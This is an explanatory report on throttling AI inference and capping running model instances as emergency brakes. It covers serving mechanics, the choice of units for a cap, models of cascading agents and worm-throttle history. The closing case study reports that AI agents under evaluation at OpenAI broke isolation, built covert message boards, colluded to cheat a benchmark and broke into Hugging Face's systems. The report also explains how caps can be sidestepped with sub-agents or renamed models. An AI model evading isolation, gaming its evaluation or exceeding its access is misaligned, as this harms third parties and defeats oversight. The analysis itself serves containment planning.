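# Throttling AI inference and capping running model instances as emergency brakes

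## What can be slowed when an AI model is running

Throttling an AI model means reducing the speed or volume at which a provider serves it, without stopping the service. An instance cap limits how many copies of the model may run at once. Either could act as a brake in an emergency, such as when software agents built on a model are breaking into company networks, or when automated systems have begun to trigger one another faster than people can follow. The provider or a government could slow the model while investigating, and the hospitals, utilities and firms that depend on the model would keep some service.

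Both measures restrict inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, and leave training unaffected. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the power to restrict inference as a separate capacity and notes that it becomes the relevant one if a dangerous model already exists. The effect of such a restriction would depend a good deal on how providers run their models.

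### From request to answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. When a user sends a prompt, software at the provider's gateway checks the account and passes the prompt to a router, which sends it to one replica. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, calls a replica a model instance and defines it as one or more chips that together hold a full copy of the model. If the replica is busy, the request waits in a queue. Large services run many replicas. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese company Ant Group that runs over 1,000 replicas of several different models on more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

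The replica answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, and the chips must read the whole model from memory again for each one. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and a single long input can saturate a GPU, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). Decode requires little arithmetic per step, so its speed depends on how fast the chips can read memory.

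Reading an entire model to generate one token for one user would leave most of the machine's computing capacity unused. Replicas therefore process many streams (output sequences in progress) together, and each pass over the model produces one token for every stream in the batch. In the usual arrangement, described in *GAUSS* (2026), finished streams leave and waiting requests join after each token step, so the batch stays full. Extra streams add little time to each pass until the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. For most models and hardware, this happens at a batch of more than 100, according to *Minions* (2025).

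Memory can limit a replica to fewer simultaneous streams. Each stream keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so the chips don't have to recompute them. Wang and colleagues put this cache at about 32 gigabytes for one request of 128,000 tokens to Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The caches for two such requests take up roughly as much memory as the model does at 16 bits per weight. A replica that could serve a hundred short chats at once may have room for only a handful of long documents.

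Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share a GPU. A long prefill blocks the decode steps of other users' requests, causing spikes in delay that *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes. To limit this, some providers split long inputs into chunks and others run the two phases on separate clusters. Separate clusters would also let an operator slow only prefill in an emergency, holding back new requests while answers already under way finish.

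### Agent sessions

A chat user reads each answer and thinks before sending another prompt, but an agent sends its next request without waiting for a person. When the model's output contains a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a program, the agent software executes it, appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model as the next request. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. An agent session consists of one such task or several in a row, and it can last minutes or days.

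Long sessions run to hundreds of requests, though most are much shorter. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sessions averaged 84 model calls, but the median was about 16, and the longest one percent had more than 1,100. The sample comes from the researchers' own daily work, so it probably leans towards heavy users. On the Ant Group platform, where people also use agents for office work and data analysis, Zheng and colleagues found a median of only two requests per session and a 99th percentile of 250.

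The top 5 percent of sessions made 56 percent of all requests in the Ant Group data. Sessions in which a person had started every task produced 80 percent of the requests in that top group, so a brake that singled out automated jobs by how they began would miss most of these requests. A person types one instruction and a long machine-driven chain follows. In these chains, the next request started a median of about 8 seconds after the previous one, which leaves little time for anybody to look at what the agent has just done.

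Most sessions open at a given moment are not running. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, 92 percent of session time was spent waiting for a human. The number of open sessions is therefore a poor measure of how much the model is doing, and the effect of an instance cap would depend heavily on whether it counts replicas, streams or sessions (discussed in the next section).

### Speed, streams and totals

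A brake can act on the number of tokens per second in each stream, on the number of streams running at once, or on the total number of tokens over some period. The first two determine the rate at which the third accumulates:

total tokens per second = streams × tokens per second per stream

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) expresses the same relation as batch size divided by time per token, and requires that the result not exceed total demand. This relation is easy to forget when proposing a limit. For example, a service running 50 streams at 40 tokens per second each, close to the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for commercial coding agents, produces 2,000 tokens per second in total.

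| | Streams | Tokens per second per stream | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any limit | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Speed halved | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Speed halved, streams doubled | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Streams halved, speed doubled | 25 | 80 | 2,000 |

A rule that halves only the speed of each stream, or only the number of streams, doesn't reduce total output if the other doubles.

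Adding streams is the easier way around a limit, because extra streams barely slow the others as long as the batch is small and the memory has room. Doubling the speed is harder, because the chips take about as long to read the model for 25 streams as for 50. The operator would have to spread each replica over more chips, at a higher cost per token, or switch to a smaller model.

Whether adding streams helps the user depends on the work. A campaign of ten thousand separate phishing messages can be split across any number of streams, because only the total output matters. A single chain of reasoning and tool calls cannot use a second stream, because each step needs the result of the one before. Much current agent work is of this kind, and in the Ant Group data, tasks built as a plain sequence account for 78 percent of requests. Such a chain depends on the speed of its one stream, and a cap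 on the number of streams does not slow it once it has a place in the batch.

Halving a model's token speed less than doubles the time an agent takes, because the agent also spends time on its tools. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the average instruction took 4.3 minutes to complete, of which 1.7 went to the model and 2.5 to tools. If the model ran at half speed and the tools ran as before, the same instruction would take about 6 minutes, or roughly 40 percent longer.

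A limit on total tokens over a period accounts for both the speed of each stream and the number of streams, but it may act too late. The service in the example produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, so under an hourly budget of 3.6 million it could run at full speed for the first thirty minutes, possibly the ones that matter most, before it had to stop. Shorter periods reduce the problem. A limit on output tokens alone would restrict quite different customers from a limit on all tokens. The median request on the Ant Group platform had about 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and nearly all of the input was old history already in the cache.

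### Where a limit can go

Limits can be set at six points along a request's path. The first is the customer account, where a provider can impose a rate limit, meaning a ceiling on requests or tokens in a given period, and can treat a power company's account differently from one opened yesterday. The second is the gateway, which receives the traffic of all accounts and can delay or refuse requests for a whole model. The provider cannot easily tell at either point which requests belong to one agent session. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the interface keeps no state, requests carry no session identifier, and intermediaries may hide where a request came from.

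The scheduler is the software that chooses which waiting requests join a replica's batch, so lowering its maximum batch size directly caps the number of streams. Lowering the chip's clock speed or capping its power is cruder, because it can slow every stream on the machine, legitimate or malicious. Restricting the power supply is cruder still. Electricity use also tracks the work done poorly. Zheng and colleagues report that on weekday nights, requests at Ant Group fell to 18 percent of their daytime level while GPU power stayed at 80 percent. Cutting power therefore does not reduce token output proportionally, at least when there is spare capacity.

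The last point where an agent can be slowed is the network, which connects it to both the model and its tools. A limit on bandwidth would have to be severe to slow text, since 188 tokens amount to about a kilobyte. Blocking traffic is more practical, so the network is better suited to cutting an agent off than to slowing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks and power among the things an AI system out of human control would need to keep operating, and therefore treats them as targets for containment.

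Limits become less selective along this sequence, but they generally become harder to dodge with a second account or a cleverly labelled request. Barnett and colleagues rate data-center controls as technologically ready and controls inside chips or in software as far from ready. They are assessing restrictions that governments could verify and an unwilling operator could not undo. A provider that wants to slow its own service has an easier job and would naturally start with software.

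### Throttle or halt

A halt stops all output for everyone it covers, whereas a throttle leaves some output, and somebody has to decide who gets it. The main argument for accepting that complication is that a full shutdown can harm customers. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of ways a developer could respond to a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its five categories are shutdown, access frequency limits, and restrictions on particular users, features or uses. Access frequency limits set hard caps on prompts, calls to outside software, end users or the number of applications. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argue that full shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications, which in some industries could cause deaths. They also expected customers to grow more dependent on the models, which would increase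 the pressure on a company not to act.

Two hypothetical cases in the same report show when each measure is appropriate. In the first, a company has raised its hourly prompt limit, which has made agents built on its model practical, and some of them are stealing trade secrets and destabilizing a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list drawn up beforehand, such as emergency services and the energy sector, and lifts the limit some months later. In the second, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past the company's filters and extract instructions for a biological weapon. The company considers keeping service for its listed customers, but removes the model altogether because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Exemptions depend on the customers' own security, and limiting the rate of answers helps little when a single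 harmful answer is enough to do the damage.

Later plans still include partial measures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places frequency limits and shutdown on one spectrum and allows for combining them. In a report from the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues ask developers to prepare containment that is "rapid and flexible". Gruetzemacher separates accidents, in which systems interact faster than people can supervise them, from cases where an AI deliberately works against human control. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for the deliberate cases, where the AI would adapt to whatever the responders did. Throttling looks better suited to accidents, although a section below considers whether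 it would stop a runaway chain of actions.

The two measures can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Wang and colleagues note that agents treat a response that comes too slowly as a failed request. Beyond some point, slowing a model therefore has the same effect on an agent as taking it down. If the agent software then tries again, the throttle adds traffic to the queue it was supposed to relieve. All of these options also require a provider between the user and the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the developer cannot limit accounts or close a gateway once people run the weights on their own machines.

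## What counts as a running instance

An instance cap needs a unit, but "instance" has more than one meaning. Engineers who run AI services usually mean a replica, which is one loaded copy of the model. People who worry about a million copies of an AI acting at once usually mean something closer to an agent with its own task. A replica processes many streams together, so one replica serving a hundred agents is a single instance by the first definition and a hundred by the second. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a method for testing serving systems, measures the number of agent sessions, the speed each active agent gets and the output of each chip separately. Whoever writes a cap has to choose between quantities like these, and caps on some of them are much easier to meet on paper while the work continues.

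### Replicas and chips

An operator can count its own replicas within seconds, because its software starts and stops them. Outsiders would need access to that software or have to take the operator's word. Even with an honest count, a cap on replicas restricts little, since the operator can run larger batches on each one, though each agent then gets its tokens more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures this trade-off. The company replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system, doubles the number of simulated agents until the service misses a speed target, and then searches for the highest number that still meets it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. A machine that is full at 180 tokens per second has room for more agents at 20, so an operator under a replica cap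 could run more agents by accepting slower ones.

Chips are easier for outsiders to count, from sales records or by inspecting a data center. Counting them is slow, though, and the count becomes a worse guide each year to how many agents the chips can serve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The number of chips is an even looser measure than computing capacity, because newer chips are faster. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

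An operator could also compress the model. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights take up, so a replica may fit on half as many chips. A smaller model trained to imitate the larger one would need even fewer chips. A cap on copies of a particular model needs a rule for whether these versions count, and an operator could argue in good faith that they don't.

### Streams, sessions and accounts

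A stream is the closest thing to a copy that is working at a given moment. The scheduler on each replica keeps an exact list of the streams in its batch, so a provider could count all its streams almost immediately, though nobody outside the company could check the count. The number changes from second to second, so a rule would have to specify whether it limits the peak or the average. One stream can also carry several jobs, as when a prompt asks for ten emails and the model writes them one after another.

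Sessions match the everyday idea of an AI worker better, but providers often can't count them, because ordinary requests carry no session identifier. They can count sessions for agents they host themselves. Anthropic's published *Rate limits* allows each customer 300 requests a minute to create hosted agents, sessions and their working environments, but lists no limit on how many sessions can be open at once. A customer who used the whole allowance for new sessions could start 18,000 an hour.

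Developers can also reorganize sessions at will. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarizes a talk by Clement Pang, whose open-source system Intent coordinates large numbers of agents. Intent divides a job among specialist agents. When one has run for a long time, it can pass its knowledge to a fresh agent and shut down. Instead of looping while they wait for automated software tests, agents can write a small script that wakes them when a signal arrives. An operator could use the same methods to stay within a session cap. One permitted session could start any number of sub-agents, and scripts could replace idle sessions, freeing their slots for busy ones.

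The number of runs can also understate the work served. Abnormal AI, an email security company, describes its own platform in *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*. When several people receive the same email, one agent run investigates it and the platform gives each of them the result. In the two months to late October 2026, the platform reused a finished investigation for about 1.04 million attempts to start one.

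Accounts are useful mainly for deciding which users to slow down. They are easy to count, and providers already attach limits to them, but they are a nearly useless measure of how many copies of a model are running, because one account may belong to a hobbyist and another to a company with thousands of agents. One user can also spread work over several accounts.

### From tokens per minute to streams and sessions

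A limit on tokens per minute avoids the question of what a copy is. Anthropic counts each customer's output tokens in real time, as the model produces them. In November 2026, customers on its Scale tier, the highest class of customer with published limits, could generate 2,000,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's leading models. Two divisions convert this into copies:

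streams = tokens per minute ÷ (60 × tokens per second per stream)

sessions = streams ÷ share of the time that each session spends generating

At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the allowance sustains about 667 continuous streams, or about 2,667 sessions that each generate a quarter of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured a speed of about 40 tokens per second, which raises the figures to 833 and 3,333. Their measurement isn't specific to Opus 5.5, but it is a better basis than the assumed speed. The table adds the three speed targets that Artificial Analysis derived from services on the market.

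| Tokens per second per stream | Continuous streams | Sessions generating a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| 40 (measured, coding agents) | 833 | 3,333 |
| 50 (assumed) | 667 | 2,667 |
| 60 | 556 | 2,222 |
| 180 | 185 | 741 |

The share of time a session spends generating can matter even more than its generation speed. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model took up about 40 percent of an agent's working time, and agents worked for only 8 percent of the time a session was open. At 40 tokens per second, the allowance would sustain about 2,100 sessions that never wait for a person, or about 26,000 that wait as much as those in the logs. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, since part of the model's time goes to reading input. Capping this customer at "833 instances" would cut its output by roughly 97 percent if an instance meant an open session like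 those in the logs, but would not change it if an instance meant a stream.

Token limits also have a loophole if they apply to each named model separately. On the Scale tier, Anthropic gives Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4 models 2,000,000 output tokens a minute each. The published Scale limits for all models total 17.6 million, almost nine times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. A customer who reached the limit on one model could move work to another. A provider under a government cap on a named model could serve the same weights under a new name. Combined limits partly close this loophole, and Anthropic already has one for Opus 4.5 to 4.8. A government could likewise set one limit for all versions derived from the same weights, but it would have to find out which versions those are.

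### The 30,000 agents at Anthropic

The best-known count of running agents is Anthropic's own. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented figures on how much of the company's research AI now does and how closely the company oversees the agents involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, also places them on the "main internal platform". Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000 "at the company". If the count covers only the main platform, 30,000 is a minimum for Anthropic as a whole, because it excludes agents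 on other platforms.

None of the three reports defines an agent, but other figures from the same release give some clues. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Spread evenly over 30,000 agents and 31 days, that is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. Requests in Ant Group's machine-driven chains are about 8 seconds apart. If a decision is roughly one call to the model, the average agent at Anthropic was busy about a tenth of the time, close to the 8 percent in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. The 30,000 would then be open sessions, most of them waiting at any given moment. This inference is loose because it compares an average with a median and a decision may not be one call.

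The number of transcripts is harder to explain. A second monitoring system, which reviews the agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two per 1,000. These figures imply between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, or a new one every three to six minutes for each of the 30,000 agents, with only two to five decisions in each. Perhaps a transcript covers only a fragment of a session, or the second system monitors more than one platform. Agents may also constantly start short-lived sub-agents, each with its own transcript. In that case, a cap on the number of agents running at once would be a poor guide to how many run in a week.

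It is also unclear how much computing the 30,000 used. If each generated text a quarter of the time, at 40 tokens per second, together they would need nine times a single Scale customer's Opus 5.5 allowance. If they spent as much of their time waiting as the sessions in Zhu's logs did, they would need little more than one such allowance.

### How many copies existing chips could run

Estimates of the world's AI hardware usually give computing power, so working out the number of model copies requires further assumptions. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from January 2026, based on financial reports and analysts' figures and expressed in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. If a replica of a frontier model takes eight such chips, the world's stock could hold about 1.9 million replicas. With 100 streams on each, a plausible batch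 for short conversations, about 190 million streams could run at once. With long documents or long agent histories, memory might limit each replica to five streams, for a total of about 9 million.

These are upper limits because they assume that every chip serves the same model. Many chips are used for training, and ownership is split among rival companies. A company with 5 percent of the stock, all of it serving one model, could run between about 500,000 and 9 million streams. The estimate is also dated, since the stock would have more than doubled by November 2026 at the growth rate Epoch AI gives for computing capacity.

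The range matters for enforcing a cap on copies by limiting chips. A cap of 100,000 streams corresponds to 8,000 chips if each replica holds 100 streams, and to 160,000 chips if it holds five. A regulator who set the limit at 160,000 chips based on long agent sessions would also allow two million short conversations at once.

### Metering use instead of counting copies

Companies that use agents heavily tend to meter them by what they consume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks its researchers' use of coding agents in dollars, at the list prices customers pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62 percent more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. This measure doesn't require knowing how many agents each researcher was running. Metering also tracks the resource that large users run short of. Abnormal AI notes that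 adding workers, the processes that run its agents, cannot overcome the rate limits of the model behind them.

For agents, the most important choice in defining a meter is whether to count the old history in each request, which the provider has already processed and stored. Anthropic leaves this cached input out of its standard limits. On the Scale tier, the limit for Opus 5.5 is 10 million uncached input tokens and 13,000 requests a minute. If the token limit covered all input, a customer could make only about 143 requests a minute at 70,000 input tokens each, the typical size at Ant Group. Under Anthropic's rule, the customer could make all 13,000, provided that each added fewer than about 770 new tokens and the output limit allowed it. A government could therefore slow agents drastically, while barely affecting short chats, by counting cached input toward the same limit.

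A limit in dollars avoids part of this difficulty, since prices already differ between models and between cached and new input. But the provider sets the prices, and if it halved them, the same limit would allow twice the use. Providers also tend to set spending limits by the month, which is far too long for an emergency. Anthropic caps Scale customers at $200,000 a month. One researcher who used as much as OpenAI's 90th percentile would reach that in under nine days, so the cap does constrain sustained work. Monthly metering suits slower problems better. For example, a government worried about job losses could tax the use of models above a certain level of capability and adjust the rate as evidence came in.

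### Which unit to use

Tokens per minute is the best main unit for an emergency brake that a provider applies to its own service. The provider already counts tokens in real time, and larger batches, sub-agents and idle sessions don't get around the limit. The limit should cover all versions of the model together. It should apply to all customers combined as well as to each one, because otherwise the total can grow with the number of accounts. It should also count output and uncached input separately.

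A token limit does not stop a customer from running many slow agents. If the danger comes from many actions happening in parallel, such as thousands of agents probing different networks, the provider should also cap the number of streams at the scheduler. Sessions are the right unit for finding and suspending particular agents, but only where the provider hosts them. Where it doesn't, the account is the smallest unit it can reliably cut off.

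Replica counts are mostly useful for planning capacity. Counting chips suits a government that wants a limit it can check without relying on the provider's software, but the government would have to keep tightening that limit. If the trends Epoch AI reports continued, holding the amount of agent work constant would mean cutting the permitted computing capacity by about 43 percent every year.

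## Whether slowing AI would slow a cascade

A cascade is a failure in which AI actions set off further AI actions, so that harm grows faster than people can follow. An agent might break into a machine and use what it finds there to start three more agents, or one automated system's output might trigger a second system, which triggers a third. An emergency throttle is meant to lengthen the time between one round of actions and the next so that responders can catch up. How much time they gain depends on what the agents spend their time on, how many of them can run, how much of the computing the throttle covers, and when somebody notices the problem.

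### The race between spread and response

Suppose the number of agents in a cascade doubles every cycle. In each cycle, an agent spends *a* minutes generating text and *b* minutes waiting on the outside world, for example for a program to finish, a server to reply or a person to open an email. A throttle changes only the generation time. If the model runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, then

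time per cycle = a/s + b

The table compares two cascades under a throttle that cuts the model to a tenth of its speed (*s* = 0.1). Both cascades have 10-minute cycles at full speed. Ten doublings mean roughly thousandfold growth.

| | Generation (*a*) | Waiting (*b*) | Ten doublings at full speed | Ten doublings at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly generating | 6 min | 4 min | 100 min | 640 min |
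| Mostly waiting | 1 min | 9 min | 100 min | 190 min |

The same throttle slows the first cascade 6.4 times and the second only 1.9 times. To slow the second as much as the first, the provider would have to run the model at about 1/55 of its normal speed, which for most customers is the same as switching it off. Ordinary coding agents fall in between. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model took up about 40 percent of an agent's working time, so a tenfold throttle would slow such agents about 4.6 times.

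Whether that is enough depends on how quickly people respond. If one agent starts the cascade and responders need 100 minutes to shut it down, they face 1,024 agents without a throttle. With a throttle from the first minute, they face about 3 agents in the mostly generating cascade and 38 in the mostly waiting one. If the throttle starts only after an hour, there are already 64 agents, and by 100 minutes there are about 99 in the mostly generating cascade and 275 in the mostly waiting one. If the shutdown takes eight hours, even a throttle that starts at once lets the mostly generating cascade reach about 180 agents, and the mostly waiting one would exceed any practical limit on targets or computing long before then.

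Small delays in monitoring therefore matter a lot at full speed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One concern in the paper is a 30-minute monitoring delay, because agents can do a great deal in that time and a sound intervention may come too late to work. In the example, 30 minutes is three doublings at full speed, but less than half a doubling for the mostly generating cascade under the throttle. This is an argument for keeping a mild limit on risky work at all times, although the limit would also slow that work when nothing is wrong.

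The model applies only if each new round needs more inference, which isn't always true. If an agent releases ordinary malware, the malware runs on the infected machines' own processors, so slowing the AI at that point has no effect on the spread.

### Caps on copies and gaps in coverage

An instance cap limits how much work can happen in parallel but doesn't slow individual agents. Suppose each agent completes one job per 10-minute cycle and the cap is 32 agents. The cascade grows normally for the first 50 minutes, then adds 32 jobs per cycle. Reaching 1,023 jobs takes 36 cycles, or six hours, compared with 10 cycles without the cap.

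The cap works equally well on both cascades in the table, so it is a better brake than the tenfold throttle for the one whose agents mostly wait. This holds only if waiting agents count toward the cap. If the cap instead covers only active streams, a limit of 32 leaves room for about 320 agents that each generate a tenth of the time. They would finish the 1,023 jobs in about 110 minutes, hardly longer than with no cap.

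A throttle is still useful against harm that needs only one agent, such as copying a database, because a cap does little against it. The slowdowns from the two measures also multiply. With the cap of 32 agents and the tenfold throttle, the 1,023 jobs would take more than 38 hours in the cascade where agents mostly generate and about 11 hours in the one where they mostly wait.

Gaps in coverage can undo much of this. Suppose a throttle stops the spread completely on 90 percent of the available computing and has no effect on the other 10 percent. If new agents land on throttled and unthrottled machines at random, the growth rate falls to a tenth, and ten doublings take about 1,000 minutes. If the agents can choose where to run, new copies will go to the unthrottled tenth. The cascade then restarts from a base one-tenth as large and grows at full speed, at least until that tenth is full. It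 needs 3.3 extra doublings, so the throttle gives responders only about 33 more minutes.

### Throttling computer worms

Engineers tested a similar brake more than twenty years ago on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine with little or no human help. Code Red infected more than 359,000 web servers in 14 hours, and Slammer reached its peak rate of 55 million scans a second within a few minutes, according to Cai, Hwang and colleagues (2005). Williamson argued in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that worms spread far faster than any response involving people, and proposed an automatic one, developed at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes new contacts less often and mostly returns to machines it has used recently. Limiting new contacts therefore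 slows the worm without affecting most users.

Twycross and Williamson built a virus throttle and tested it with real worms (*Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, 2003). The throttle let a computer connect freely to the last five machines it had contacted. It queued requests to any other machine and released the requests for one destination each second. If the queue reached 100 requests, the throttle blocked all further connections. On a testbed of 16 small servers, it stopped the Nimda worm in less than a second. When 75 percent of the machines had the throttle, worms spread substantially less across the whole network.

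The successful system combined a throttle with a halt. Slowing the connections made the queue grow, and a long queue was good evidence of a worm, so the throttle also served as the detector. Mistakes did little harm, because when a legitimate program made too many connections at once, its user usually didn't notice the delay. Williamson later designed a version for email, where a virus sends messages much faster than a person does and to different addresses.

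A worm could avoid the block by slowing down. If it tried two new machines a second, it would fill the queue in 100 seconds, but at one a second it would never fill the queue and could still try 86,400 machines a day. Limiting worms to that rate would still have been a large improvement. A worm like Code Red, picking at random from the 4.3 billion addresses on the internet at the time, would have reached a vulnerable server about once in 12,000 attempts. At one attempt per second, each infected machine would have found a new victim roughly every 3.3 hours, slowly enough for people to respond.

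Limiting each machine's total number of attempts can end the outbreak. If each machine could make only 10,000 attempts before somebody checked it, it would infect 0.84 others on average, so each generation of infections would be smaller than the last. A rate limit can't achieve this alone, because a slow worm that nobody removes eventually infects just as many machines. The equivalent for AI would be a total token budget for each agent, small enough that an agent sets off fewer than one further agent on average before the budget runs out.

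Later research by Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) examined partial deployment of rate limits. They found that limiting individual computers, or the routers at the edge of a network, slows a worm only in proportion to the number of machines or routers limited. Limits on backbone routers, which carry traffic for many networks, worked about as well as a limit on every computer they covered. This result also held when the model included people patching machines during the outbreak. An AI provider's gateway resembles a backbone router because every request to a hosted model passes through it. One provider could therefore throttle all its customers without their cooperation. However, the gateway covers only that provider's models, and the finding of proportional slowing assumes a worm that doesn't seek out unprotected machines.

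The worm results are too optimistic a guide to AI agents for two reasons. Worm throttles depended on normal and infected machines behaving very differently, and nobody has shown such a clear difference for agents. A coding agent doing what its user asked already sends a request every few seconds, often for hours. The worms in the tests also followed fixed programs and couldn't look for another route when throttled.

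### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information on how the benchmark scored their work.

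The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an earlier message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline. |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume. |
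| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment. |

The incident is a useful test because it is well documented and because speed, numbers and late detection all played some part in it.

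#### Speed

The agents moved quickly at key moments, but their average pace was modest. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, according to its account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is fewer than three a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on July 11, the busiest day, or about five a minute. A small team of human attackers could type commands at that rate, but would have had more trouble exploiting each success so quickly. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

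The agents took about three days to get from setting up the new message board to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, which they did on July 11. The cycle-time model can be used to estimate roughly how a tenfold throttle would have changed that date. If it had slowed the agents by a factor of 1.9 to 6.4, as in the two worked cases, they would have reached that point between July 14 and July 27. The later part of that range is more likely because these agents reasoned at great length.

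A throttle would not necessarily have helped OpenAI catch the agents first. Its July 19 alert was a reaction to something the agents did on OpenAI's own systems, so a throttle would have delayed the alert too. Slowing agents gives responders an advantage only if they can learn of the problem from something whose timing the agents don't control, such as a weekly log review or an outside warning, and not just from the damage itself.

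#### Numbers

There is better evidence that the number of agents mattered. METR concluded that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result, which makes sense only in a group. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

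A cap would have needed to be very low to prevent the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 of them had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had a shared method of cheating on the benchmark within four hours. A cap of a few hundred agents might have made the attack smaller, but it would still have left enough of them to build the board and share what they found.

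Limits designed for large customers would not have helped either. If all 1,200 agents had run at once, each generating 40 tokens per second for 40 percent of the time, they would have produced about 1.2 million output tokens a minute. Anthropic's standard allowance for one Scale customer on Opus 5.5 is 2 million a minute. The two figures involve different companies and different kinds of model, but comparing them shows how little output a serious incident may need.

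The incident also offers some evidence about the effect of running fewer agents. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, and METR could not establish why. They included every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. Recorded actions against Hugging Face fell by half that day, to 3,892, and then to 1,130 on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access. The drop is consistent with fewer agents doing less harm, but METR also attributes it to the lack of useful results. According to OpenAI's timeline, some of the largest gains in access came on July 12, when the remaining agents could build on what the larger group had achieved. Agents still running after a cap imposed in the middle of a cascade would likewise be able to use what had already been learned.

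#### Late detection

Late detection appears to have been decisive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Staff traced the June 27 alert to the evaluation but let the evaluation continue. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not understand the significance of the message board, and evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI had at least two opportunities to prevent the attack with an ordinary halt.

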